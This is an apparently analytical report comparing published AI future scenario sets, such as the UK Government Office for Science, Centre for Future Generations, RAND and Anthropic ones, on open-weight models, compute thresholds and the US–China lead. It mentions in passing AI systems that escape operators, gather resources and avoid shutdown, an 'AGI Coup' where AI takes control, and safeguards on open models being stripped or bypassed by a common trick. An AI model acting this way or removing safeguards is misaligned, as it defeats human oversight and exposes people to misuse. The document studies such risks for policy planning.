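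The clearest difference for Britain is in cyber risk. AI-enabled attacks are common in Slow Burn, but defenders mostly keep pace, partly because AI finds and fixes weaknesses in software. In Open Frontier, attackers are generally ahead. States and criminal groups use AI to run campaigns that last for weeks, and some attacks disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators also occasionally lose control of an AI system, which then gathers resources and avoids shutdown.

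In Open Frontier, Britain also has more suppliers to choose from and depends less on the United States. Some dependence remains in a new form, since Chinese systems are the default in most countries outside the United States and Europe, and Western regulators have little influence over them. In Slow Burn, the United States keeps its narrow lead. Most British businesses that use AI rent it through the cloud, and only a few run models on their own machines.

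The office says less about where the profits go in these two worlds than it does in Transformation Economy. In Slow Burn the gains are small, so there is less to share out. In Open Frontier the frontier companies lose value while businesses adapt open-weight models at minimal cost, which suggests that more of the gain goes to AI users. The size of that gain is unclear, because the office calls the boost to the economy "modest" in its summary and "considerable" in an annex.

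However, distribution is only one of four factors that change by two points between these worlds. The others are security, adoption and labour displacement. Some of these changes are effects of openness, and a planner should count them as such. For example, cheap open-weight models lead more firms to use AI, and people can remove the models' safeguards. Other differences have separate causes. Public opposition to AI is considerable in Slow Burn and mixed in Open Frontier, which would affect adoption whoever owned the models. More importantly, technical limits and shortages slow progress in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict slows it by disrupting the supply of chips. Countries in conflict attack each other's computers, so some of the extra cyberattacks in Open Frontier would probably happen even if every model were closed.

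How much this matters depends on the decision. A hospital checking whether its cyber defences would hold up in Open Frontier can use the story as it is, because those defences have to withstand the attacks whatever their cause. An official considering limits on open-weight models needs to know how many of the attacks those models make possible, and can't estimate that even roughly from this pair. A third story with the conflict but without the strong open models would help a great deal.

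### Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy

In the other pair, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, and the office again describes it in nearly identical terms. The distribution score is 3 in Augmented Growth and 1 in Transformation Economy. In both, US companies make the leading systems, and the US government steers them through policy without owning them. But Transformation Economy has two such companies instead of several, and they also control important inputs and the routes by which AI reaches customers.

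This leaves Britain in a much weaker position. Other countries rely on foreign AI for productivity and defence, and some keep access to the best systems only if they align politically with the supplier's government. Britain's trade deficit in technology gives it little leverage in negotiations. In Augmented Growth, by contrast, Britain and its allies agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, even though they can't fully check who complies.

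Profits leave the country in Transformation Economy for two reasons. British firms pay foreign companies for access to their models, and Britain relies increasingly on cloud services elsewhere in Europe because expensive energy and slow planning rules limit the computing power it can supply itself. Only the first reason has much to do with who owns the models. Augmented Growth also has a shortage of data centres and grid capacity, so more computing capacity in Britain would help in both scenarios, and a minister could support it without knowing which one was coming. A tougher competition policy, or a deal with other countries to bargain jointly with suppliers, looks much more valuable when there are two sellers than when there are several.

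The wider economic contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy has less to do with distribution than it first appears, because the office explains it mainly through jobs. Augmented Growth has an economic boom, while in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches recession levels and growth falls. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and practical limits keep people involved in most tasks, and AI makes them more productive. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces workers, only half of those displaced find new work, and weak consumer spending cancels out nearly all of the expected growth. Two dominant companies might make this outcome more likely, but several competing companies could also sell software that replaces workers.

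The pattern for cyber risk is the reverse of that in the slower pair. Transformation Economy, the more concentrated world, has slightly worse security than Augmented Growth, with a score of 4 against 5. Serious malicious use continues there, and open-weight models still give attackers significant help although they are 18 months behind. Keeping the best models closed may therefore not be enough, because once AI is this capable, even old models are dangerous. But the pair is a weak test of concentration. Global cooperation differs by four points between the two worlds, twice as much as distribution, and shared standards could easily explain why Augmented Growth is safer. The pair may be a better test of whether international agreements are worth the effort.

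Neither pair covers the whole distribution axis. One goes from 3 to 5 with weaker AI, and the other from 1 to 3 with stronger AI. Combining them to estimate the effect of moving from a closed world to an open one only works if openness has the same effect at both levels of capability. The security scores don't support that assumption, since they fall with greater openness in one pair and rise in the other. Take-Off isn't paired with another scenario, so the set can't show how diffusion would matter with the most capable AI, where control over it would presumably matter most.

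### Wide use without wide access

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The assumption is reasonable, and the scores mostly follow it, with adoption at 1 and 3 in the two slow scenarios and 4 or 5 in the others. But capability and distribution diverge in this set, so the assumption also affects what the scenarios imply about access. Adoption is highest in Transformation Economy, which has the lowest distribution score. A reader could easily conclude that concentration helps AI spread through the economy, when the high adoption may be due entirely to more capable AI.

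The experts consulted in 2023 thought that big companies are better at getting people to use new technology. In 2026 the office expects capable and accessible open-weight models to broaden adoption, but thinks that adoption could also be very high in a concentrated market. Adoption is higher in the more open scenario of the slower pair and in the more concentrated scenario of the faster pair.

The office acknowledges that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption, particularly if access were heavily constrained, but none of the five scenarios shows this. In Take-Off, the government holds back the best systems, but the public gets slightly older ones cheaply and adoption is 4. The 2023 set came closer with Unpredictable Advanced AI, where capability was 5 and use only 2, but use was low because many people found the freely available systems too dangerous or too difficult to use. If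 excellent AI existed but small firms couldn't get it, subsidised AI training for them would be largely wasted. A business department planning such a subsidy would want to consider that case, but would have to write the scenario itself.

### Telling the worlds apart in time

The office asks planners to work out how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. This is difficult for diffusion because much of what separates the scenarios happens late. For example, AI reaches the level described in Transformation Economy only from 2029. A fall in the value of AI companies in 2028 would fit both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so planners could learn little about access from it without knowing the cause. In Open Frontier, frontier companies lose value because businesses have moved to cheaper open-weight models. Officials could start to track that shift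 now by surveying firms about which models they run. A hospital that signs a five-year contract in 2026 will have committed before most of these signs appear, so it would do better to negotiate a right to leave in 2028 or 2029 than to rely on recognising the right scenario in advance.

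## The Centre for Future Generations scenarios: openness as a yes-or-no parameter

The British access score combines things that can change separately, such as the number of developers and the gap between open and closed models. The Centre for Future Generations separated some of them by asking yes-or-no questions about each future. An official who disagrees with one answer can change it and keep the others, which isn't possible with a single score. The set also includes a world where AI advances very fast and anyone can download strong models, which the 2026 British scenarios lack.

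### From 25 parameters to ten endings

The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and began with 25 parameters. It chose them for decision relevance, meaning that a change in the parameter would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international AI agreement should cover. This criterion resembles the regret test, but the team applied it to one parameter at a time and didn't name the options a decision-maker would choose between.

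It then kept nine parameters for their causal independence, dropping "upstream" causes, such as the supply of chips, and "downstream" effects, such as job losses. Six concern useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment (whether AI shares its developer's goals), rivalry between the US and China, and a global safety agreement. The other three represent diffusion.

| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
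|---|---|
| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download the weights of at least one model whose training took more than 10^27 operations |
| Clear front-runner | One developer (a company, a government project or an international consortium) is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |

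Together, these questions distinguish scenarios that a single scale would treat as the same. In Big AI, Chinese firms are more than a year behind the US, where three companies are about level. A European buyer can therefore choose between several sellers, but all of them are in the US.

The Centre dropped mass uptake along with other downstream effects, which makes sense for a study of how AI develops. But a ministry deciding whether to spend money on access to AI or on teaching people to use it would want to compare two scenarios with the same access but different uptake, and the method wasn't designed to produce them.

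Protection against theft was one of the upstream causes. In the scenario Arms race, China steals model weights from the leading US company and catches up by June 2027. The theft spreads the capability to a rival state, but it doesn't change the answer on open-weight models because the public never gets the weights. The spread shows up only in the answer about the US lead.

To reduce the 512 possible combinations, the team examined pairs and triplets of answers, removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. After comments from 20 experts, these became five scenarios with two endings each. While grouping, the team asked whether changing one parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would change a story in a way that mattered. If it didn't, the team merged that version into another scenario. This reduced repetition,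 but it also made the final set less likely to include matched pairs, meaning scenarios that differ in only one parameter.

One removal depends on a parameter that the Centre defines in two ways. The Centre ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead, unless there is a global agreement. Under the table's definition, an American front-runner can't have a narrow lead, but a Chinese one could be a year ahead of everybody, so the rule removes a clear Chinese lead. However, when the Centre explains the rule, it describes the same parameter as the US being at least a year ahead, which is nearly the opposite.

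The Centre arranges the five scenarios on two axes, one running from gradual to fast progress and the other from development by many competing actors to development under a single dominant one. Özcan and colleagues say the axes are not precisely defined and each scenario's position is approximate. The second axis is hard to apply to Big AI, where five US firms lead the market and no single one dominates, yet the story is about concentrated power. The axis also covers only who develops AI, so it doesn't capture that in Take-off, the two companies that pull far ahead of their domestic rivals both release models that anyone can download.

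### Why 10^27 operations is a poor measure of openness

The threshold looked reasonable in April 2025. The Centre took xAI's Grok 3 as the largest training run of 2024, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Even at the slowest growth rate in its scenarios, 2.5 times a year, the largest run would have exceeded 10^27 by the end of 2025. A "yes" would therefore have meant that the public could download a next-generation model.

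*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the very strongest Claude models may have used more. But if Anthropic published the weights of a model that took under 10^26, the answer would not change to "yes".

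The threshold can also produce a misleading "yes". Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher, at 150 against 147. Both compute estimates are speculative, but a gap that large suggests a developer can use far more compute than a competitor and still produce a weaker model. In one of the Centre's endings, the leading companies are on course to pass 10^28 operations by the end of 2027. An open model just above the threshold would then have used about a tenth of the compute of the best closed models.

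A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in about two years. At that rate, a developer in 2030 could match a 10^27-operation model from 2025 with roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the annual gain at about sixfold, in which case the tenfold drop would take around 15 months.

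The gap between open and closed models also doesn't simply follow the gap in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Given such differences, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the top closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones.

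Compute does have advantages as a measure, since it is a single number that a developer knows before releasing a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using it in regulation, but advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is more critical, arguing that nearly every major AI regulation relies on the belief that ever larger initial training runs drive progress, and that recent events have undermined this belief.

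The problem matters for policy because the Centre's scenarios also use compute thresholds as legal limits. In three of the four endings compared below, governments restrict open models above 10^26 operations. On Anthropic's figures, a ban on publishing models above that threshold would still let a company release the weights of most of the Claude models from 2026. It also wouldn't affect Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute is below even that lower threshold.

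The Centre was mainly worried about misuse, so a test of what open models can do would have served it better. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An earlier model in the series, GLM-4.7, took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 operations, so GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 200 times as much to reach the threshold. The danger the parameter was meant to flag has probably arrived while the answer is still "no".

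A hospital choosing between foreign frontier models and open-weight ones would benefit more from a question about lag, such as whether the best open model is within six months of the best closed one. The answer is yes for general capability but probably no for cyber capability, based on Epoch AI's figures. The lag question is also yes-or-no, so the weakness is in the Centre's choice of threshold, not the format.

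### The missing world: strong open models without large-scale misuse

Of the combinations the Centre excluded, the most important for studying diffusion is the one in which open-weight models match closed ones without large-scale misuse. The Centre accepts that this is plausible, but it considered scenarios with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

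This is a fair reason if the reader wants to test defences, but an official deciding whether to restrict open models also needs to know what people would lose. If strong open models always come with serious misuse in the scenarios, restricting them will tend to look safer. The official never sees a scenario where restriction was a mistake because it took cheap and useful models away from people who would have used them well.

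In Take-off, the same open releases bring both benefits and harms. The Chinese company UnboundAI releases strong models openly, partly because it fears US firms will dominate the world. European organisations benefit from the choice. Then a terrorist group uses a version without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and governments narrowly prevent an outbreak. Comparing the scenario's two endings doesn't isolate the effects of openness, because they branch after these releases and differ mainly in whether the AI systems turn out to be aligned.

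The Centre says that open-weight models spread innovation and help prevent the concentration of power, and it recommends building defences that adapt to new threats instead of relying only on control over access. If that policy succeeded, strong open models would be available without large-scale misuse. Because the set omits this outcome, readers can't use it to judge how much the recommended policy might achieve.

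The Centre's notation for this exclusion also contradicts its prose. The prose excludes worlds with open models but no misuse, whereas the notation excludes worlds with powerful open-weight models but no guardrails, which are the worlds the Centre wanted to keep. Each rule would remove a different 128 of the 512 combinations. The published stories mostly follow the prose, so the notation is probably a mistake.

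Correcting it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the guardrails parameter covers only closed frontier models and biological design tools. A world could have excellent guardrails on every closed model and still suffer badly from the misuse of open ones. Misuse also counts as large-scale only if it causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in economic damage, or a shift of more than 3% in election results, so a crime wave that bankrupted thousands of small firms might not qualify.

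### A bright winter and Decentralised mayhem

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the scenarios in full. The first scenario, Plateau, has one storyline until mid-2027. AI companies run short of good training data, and investment falls. Some firms release older or smaller models that people can run on phones and laptops. FrontierAI, the fictional market leader, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times the compute of any public model.

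In A bright winter, the new model is only slightly better. AI stocks crash and many start-ups fold, but existing open models keep prices low and people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, although large firms and essential services defend themselves well with AI.

In Decentralised mayhem, the training run succeeds and produces an agent that can work reliably on long tasks. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and within four months a company called OmniAI has an open-weight model that is about as good. As precautions, OmniAI holds back the software that turns the model into an agent and designs the weights to resist harmful changes. Volunteers quickly write their own version of the software, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken the other safeguard without making the model worse. Hackers then overwhelm smaller companies, retailers and local governments.

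These endings differ mainly in capability. People can download useful models in both, but those models are strong enough to do serious damage only in Decentralised mayhem. The pair suggests that openness becomes more dangerous as AI improves, which is plausible. It can't show how much of the damage openness causes, because no ending has FrontierAI succeeding while OmniAI keeps its model closed.

The pair is more useful for deciding when to spend on security. In Decentralised mayhem, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models in 2028, after the dangerous weights have spread. Governments had reasons to wait, since open models let public services use AI while keeping control of sensitive data. Cybercrime rises in both endings, so better defences for small firms and local governments would help in either, but they would have to be in place before the strong open models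 arrived. Without these defences, small firms end up paying closed AI companies for protection.

The later ban matters more to the hospital's choice of software than this contrast does. Hackers can attack the hospital whether it rents a foreign model or runs an open one, so it needs stronger defences either way. But if it had built on open models, it might find after the ban that nobody was allowed to publish a strong successor.

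### The agent economy and Silicon blackmail

The two endings of Big AI are closer to a matched pair. In both, five US companies lead, a chip shortage holds China back, and OmniAI has stopped releasing its best models after pressure from investors. AI agents can do much office work but still need supervision. In Silicon blackmail, training compute grows somewhat more slowly and AI research is less automated, because companies concentrate on selling products.

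The US government restricts open models in both endings, but in different ways. In The agent economy, it effectively bans the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Europe responds by requiring all models developed with public money to be open. A large European computing centre is nearly ready, and the European company NimbusAI uses it to train a model that rivals the best US systems at most popular tasks. One of the five US firms leaves the EU and the other four stay. Users who dislike American products can often switch to European or community models.

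In Silicon blackmail, the US government stops cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models and claims the rule applies abroad. It threatens to tighten limits on chip exports if other countries don't comply. The EU responds with heavier penalties and surprise audits under its technology laws, and two US firms suspend their services. Europe now has few open alternatives. The remaining three firms lobby for weaker rules, hint that they might leave, and begin to pause operations when the EU refuses to give in.

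The contrast matters to European policymakers deciding whether to build an alternative before confronting foreign suppliers. A US firm's threat to leave does little damage in The agent economy, where customers can go elsewhere, but it could cripple Europe's competitiveness in Silicon blackmail. Similarly, a contract for foreign frontier models was the hospital's best option in the closed world under the invented payoffs used earlier, but that assumed the supplier would stay. In a closed world where the supplier might leave, the hospital could do better with an open model it has already downloaded, even a weaker one.

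However, the pair doesn't show that European investment makes the difference, because the reach of the US rule and Europe's response to it also change. In Silicon blackmail, the five firms also appear to have agreed informally not to compete in some markets. NimbusAI might have failed if the United States had cut off its chips. A minister deciding whether to pay for a computing centre would need a third ending, in which the harsher US rule applies and a European centre is ready to run.

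The agent economy also comes close to the combination that the Centre meant to leave out. Its open agents are only slightly worse than the best closed ones, and the story contains no mention of large-scale misuse after their release. Readers can therefore see some benefits of openness, such as bargaining power and a choice of suppliers. But the ending includes almost nothing about how people protect themselves against misuse, so a security official can't tell whether defences or luck prevented it.

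Planners could at least tell in early 2027 which ending was coming by checking whether the US rule applied to cloud providers abroad. The final confrontation comes in 2028, which might leave time to find another supplier, but a hospital that depended on one of the first two firms to suspend services would have only a few months.

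## Geopolitical scenarios: diffusion as a lead between countries

One of the Centre for Future Generations' yes-or-no questions was whether the United States leads China by less than a year. Several other scenario sets, most of them American, represent diffusion mainly as that lead. They deal more with how far rival states trail the leader than with whether a hospital or a small firm can get the same systems.

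The scenario sets also differ on where the lead comes from. In some, it is a condition that governments have to cope with, and in others it results from what governments do. A planner can use the first kind to test an export control, but there is little left to test if a scenario already assumes that the control produces the lead.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will transform the world. They drew on existing research and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and arranged the futures on two axes. The centralisation axis runs from development by one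 actor or a small coalition to development by many. The outcome axis has four values, which depend on whose power AGI increases and whether anyone builds it.

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | Cold War 2: the US and China are level | Authoritarian Advantage: China dominates |
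| AGI weakens both sides | The Wild Frontier: almost anyone can build AGI | The AGI Coup: AI systems take control |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle: a treaty after an accident | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China risks war |

The middle column covers very different degrees of diffusion. In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and the United States and China crowd out almost everyone else. In The Wild Frontier, it is cheap, and owners publish the weights or lose them to thieves, so even political radicals have it. The right-hand column also varies, since several companies race each other in The AGI Coup. A planner has to read each scenario to learn how far AGI has spread, because the column doesn't show it.

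Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not fully independent. If training becomes cheaper, more actors can build powerful AI, and the United States finds it harder to dominate. The experts they interviewed thought governments could also affect centralisation through export controls on chips, rules about who may do AI research, and decisions to fund a few developers or many.

### The New '90s and Cold War 2

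In The New '90s, US companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides against wide diffusion. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it. The scenario's possible explanations for this lead are that export controls kept China short of chips, tight security prevented theft, or foreign developers failed to find a method that needs fewer chips.

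In Cold War 2, each country tries to deny the other research and resources, and both end up with roughly equivalent AGI anyway. The United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Automated weapons raise the risk of an accidental war, and the two governments have little room to cooperate on safety.

In The New '90s, the United States decides who gets the best AI systems and on what terms, so a British hospital's access would depend on that decision. In Cold War 2, the hospital has two possible suppliers, but each superpower is trying to lock other countries into its own technology, so the hospital might not get to choose between them.

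The pair is much less useful to a US official deciding on export controls. Attempts to deny China resources may succeed in The New '90s and clearly fail in Cold War 2. The main reason given for the failure is that the inputs to AGI have become relatively available, which does little to explain why the controls didn't restrict them.

A planner who adds a policy to a world needs the outcome to be open, but the RAND set's outcome axis makes what happens to US power part of each world's definition. If an official added export controls to Cold War 2 and judged that they would restore the US lead, the result would no longer be Cold War 2.

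Outcomes can still be a good place to start. Lempert's water scenarios also worked back from an outcome to the conditions behind it. Pavel and colleagues do something similar by hand, drawing on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which analysts identify a plan's assumptions and look for signs that they are about to fail. After each story, they list the assumptions it needs. The New '90s, for example, requires the United States to depend far less on other countries for AI than in the other stories.

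But Lempert had 200 simulated runs and could check how often the conditions led to failure. A single story for each outcome shows only one way to reach it. The RAND team chose its futures for their impact, not their likelihood. It draws no specific policy recommendations from the assumptions, which seems right given the method.

The scenario in which democracies lead assumes that staying ahead in AI brings geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is unclear, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits unless a shortage of computing power stops it from catching up. This question matters for every scenario set in which countries compete for a lead.

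### Are breakthroughs easy to copy?

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, made that uncertainty one of three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article. They ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or stay "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop growing for a while. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using and cheaply reproducing what others invent.

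The article covers all eight worlds that result from three questions with two answers each. This is a full factorial design, like the one Mengesha and colleagues used for AI crises, so each world can be paired with another that differs only in how easy copying is. The worlds are easy to compare because they contain mostly policy advice and little story. The table shows how the advice changes with the ease of copying when China is racing.

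| AI progress | Policy | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Export controls | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce | Nearly useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Superintelligence | Frontier spending | Perhaps an emergency programme like the Manhattan Project | Keep it high, and match every advance with new defences |
| Bounded and jagged | Export controls | Still valuable for slowing China | Less valuable, and in extreme cases harmful |
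| Bounded and jagged | Frontier spending | Sustained, but below emergency levels | Keep pace with China, and make spreading US systems abroad a core aim |

The ease of copying changes the advice on export controls more than the advice on spending. As long as China races, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to stay at the frontier in all four worlds. But investors put less money into a breakthrough that competitors can soon copy, while the government still has security reasons to want it. When copying is easy, the government may therefore need to provide a larger share of the money, even though the lead is shorter.

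How easily AI can be copied affects spending more when China isn't racing. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the United States should spend enough to reach it but doesn't need an emergency programme. If it is easy to copy, holding back becomes somewhat more attractive, because an American breakthrough could start the spread that Washington fears. Sullivan and Feldman still consider this risky, since China might race in secret. If AI stays bounded and is easy to copy, investment follows expected sales and open-source models probably dominate. Of the eight worlds, the hospital would have the strongest case for building on open-weight models in this one.

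Beliefs about copying also seem to affect the advice people give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

A finding that copying is easy can support opposite decisions about chip controls, the policy that the copying question bears on most. Copying can be easy because of theft, training on older hardware, distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), or a good Chinese alternative to American chips. Sullivan and Feldman say that chip controls would be essentially useless if China built such an alternative, but would still delay China if it relied on distillation or theft. An official reviewing the controls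 would do better to ask whether China could catch up without American chips.

That version would also help with another difficulty the two authors acknowledge, which is that export controls can themselves make copying harder. If copying is hard only because of the controls, an official who concludes that it is hard, and that the controls are therefore worth keeping, has treated their effect as if it were independent of them. Whether China could catch up under strict controls depends much less on what Washington decides.

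The answers also influence one another. China has less reason to race if it can copy easily, and Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence. A world where superintelligence exists, copying is hard and China stays out of the race may therefore not last long enough to base a five-year plan on.

Their framework does better on warning signs. They want US intelligence agencies to track how quickly rivals replicate new capabilities, and officials to update their odds on each world as evidence comes in. Some evidence is now available. In October, Sullivan put the US lead at about six months and credited it largely to better access to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That is well below the lead of more than a year in The New '90s.

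Sullivan also said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. This suggests that China keeps up partly because the controls leak, not because it no longer needs American chips. Sullivan served in the administration that imposed many of the controls, so he isn't a neutral judge. But in a February interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he called easy copying a "totally credible scenario" while still defending the controls. Those positions are consistent if the copying depends mainly on distillation and leaks.

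### Who has AGI, and who benefits

A simpler way to represent the lead is to record only which countries have AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines four phases of US–China competition: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, or both have it. The lag is the time between the first state getting AGI and the second getting it.

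The phases suit decisions that depend on which country gets AGI first. For example, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Such a plan is useful only while China alone has AGI, but officials have to make it earlier. The phases are less suited to deciding how much a head start is worth, because they don't distinguish a lead of three weeks from one of three years. CNAS also warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. Officials might then learn which phase they were in only after it had ended.

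Having AGI would not automatically bring dominance. According to CNAS, a state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not be able to if AGI cost more than other ways of doing the same job. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including ones to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology other countries use. China could trail at the frontier and still lead in one of these. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical, describing how US policy came to rest on the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The same criticism applies to a scenario that states a country's lead in months but is vague about the benefits of that lead.

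Most countries will not lead in AI whatever happens between the United States and China, so their governments have more reason to ask whether they will benefit from AI than who will lead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took up the question of benefit at an October 2024 meeting on AI governance that focused on emerging and developing economies. OECD (2024) describes four scenarios on a grid whose axes are "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". The ideal scenario achieves both, the worst achieves neither, and the other two each put one ahead of the other.

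The grid includes a world that is both safe and open, which is missing from the British scenarios. It also separates access from safety, so participants could discuss one without assuming the other. However, the axes represent what the global governance system prioritizes, so the grid has no separate place for a system that gives access high priority but still fails to deliver affordable AI to a rural clinic.

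The scenarios also come graded as ideal, suboptimal or worst. The grades help a meeting agree on what to aim for, but they are less helpful to a government that has to accept some loss of safety in return for wider access, because the grid marks both mixed worlds as suboptimal without showing which is worse. The grid also has no axis for market power. The OECD's account of the meeting lists competitive markets and shifting global power among the themes participants discussed in every scenario, so who owns the systems could vary within each world.

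### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Sullivan and Feldman treat the ease of copying mostly as a fact that Washington has to discover. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), by contrast, the US lead depends almost entirely on what Washington does. In one scenario, policymakers close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling US models, and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. By 2028 US models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, policymakers loosen the controls or fail to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then puts its models to use faster and more effectively at home, and sells cheap systems abroad that are good enough for many buyers.

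Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells closed models and competes with Chinese companies that give theirs away or charge little for them. The policies it requests would limit those competitors' access to chips, stop them from learning from its models and promote American AI abroad. Sullivan and Feldman, who support export controls, describe such restrictions as part of an "implicit subsidy" that has raised the value of American firms.

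Anthropic argues that computing power is the main limit on Chinese developers, who have plenty of talent, energy and data. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that Chinese executives complain of a shortage. It says Chinese companies stay close to their US rivals because they smuggle chips, rent computing power in other countries, and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil US models. US prosecutors have charged three people, for instance, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic argues that clever methods can't replace chips for long, because developers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

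A rough calculation made for this report suggests that the claimed lead is at least plausible. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a country that knows the leader's methods but has only a sixth of its computing power would be about a year behind. If China has 40% as much computing power as the United States, which is roughly Sullivan's estimate using Nvidia as a proxy for the whole US supply, the lag would be six months. At 4%, it would be about 22 months.

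Partial enforcement would produce a shorter lag than Anthropic hopes for. Cutting China's share from 40% to 20% would lengthen the lag only to about 11 months, and the share would have to fall to about 17% for the lag to reach the bottom of Anthropic's range. The close match with Sullivan's six months may be a coincidence. Growth in China's own computing power and continued distillation would shorten these lags, while secrecy about methods would lengthen them.

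If Kaplan's figures are right and most of the Claude models from 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, China may be able to carry out similar training runs even under tighter controls. A chip shortage would then hurt Chinese developers mainly by limiting their experiments and the number of customers they could serve. This might still be a serious handicap, but it is a less direct route to a two-year lead in capability.

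Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies are under pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks they would go better if the United States were well ahead.

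A long lead could also make the world more dangerous. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, America's advantage deters aggression. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing US lead and a shortage of chips convince Chinese leaders that they will fall behind permanently, and they threaten military action over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Chip controls help maintain a large American lead in both scenarios. A US official considering tighter controls would want to test them against both Chinese responses, but Anthropic's two scenarios include only the peaceful one.

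### A condition tests a policy and a result argues for one

The main gap in Anthropic's pair is easier to see if the policy and the world it operates in are kept apart.

| Policy | Strict controls would hold China back | China could catch up anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The US tightens controls | Anthropic's favourable scenario | Missing, though close to RAND's Cold War 2 |
| The US leaves loopholes open | Anthropic's unfavourable scenario | Missing |

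Both of Anthropic's scenarios assume that controls would work. Comparing them shows how much the United States would lose by failing to act, if Anthropic is right about chips. It can't show whether the policy is a good bet, because neither scenario shows the policy failing. Anthropic discusses that possibility and says there is little evidence that China's own chip industry will catch up, but a reader who doubts this forecast has no scenario to plan with.

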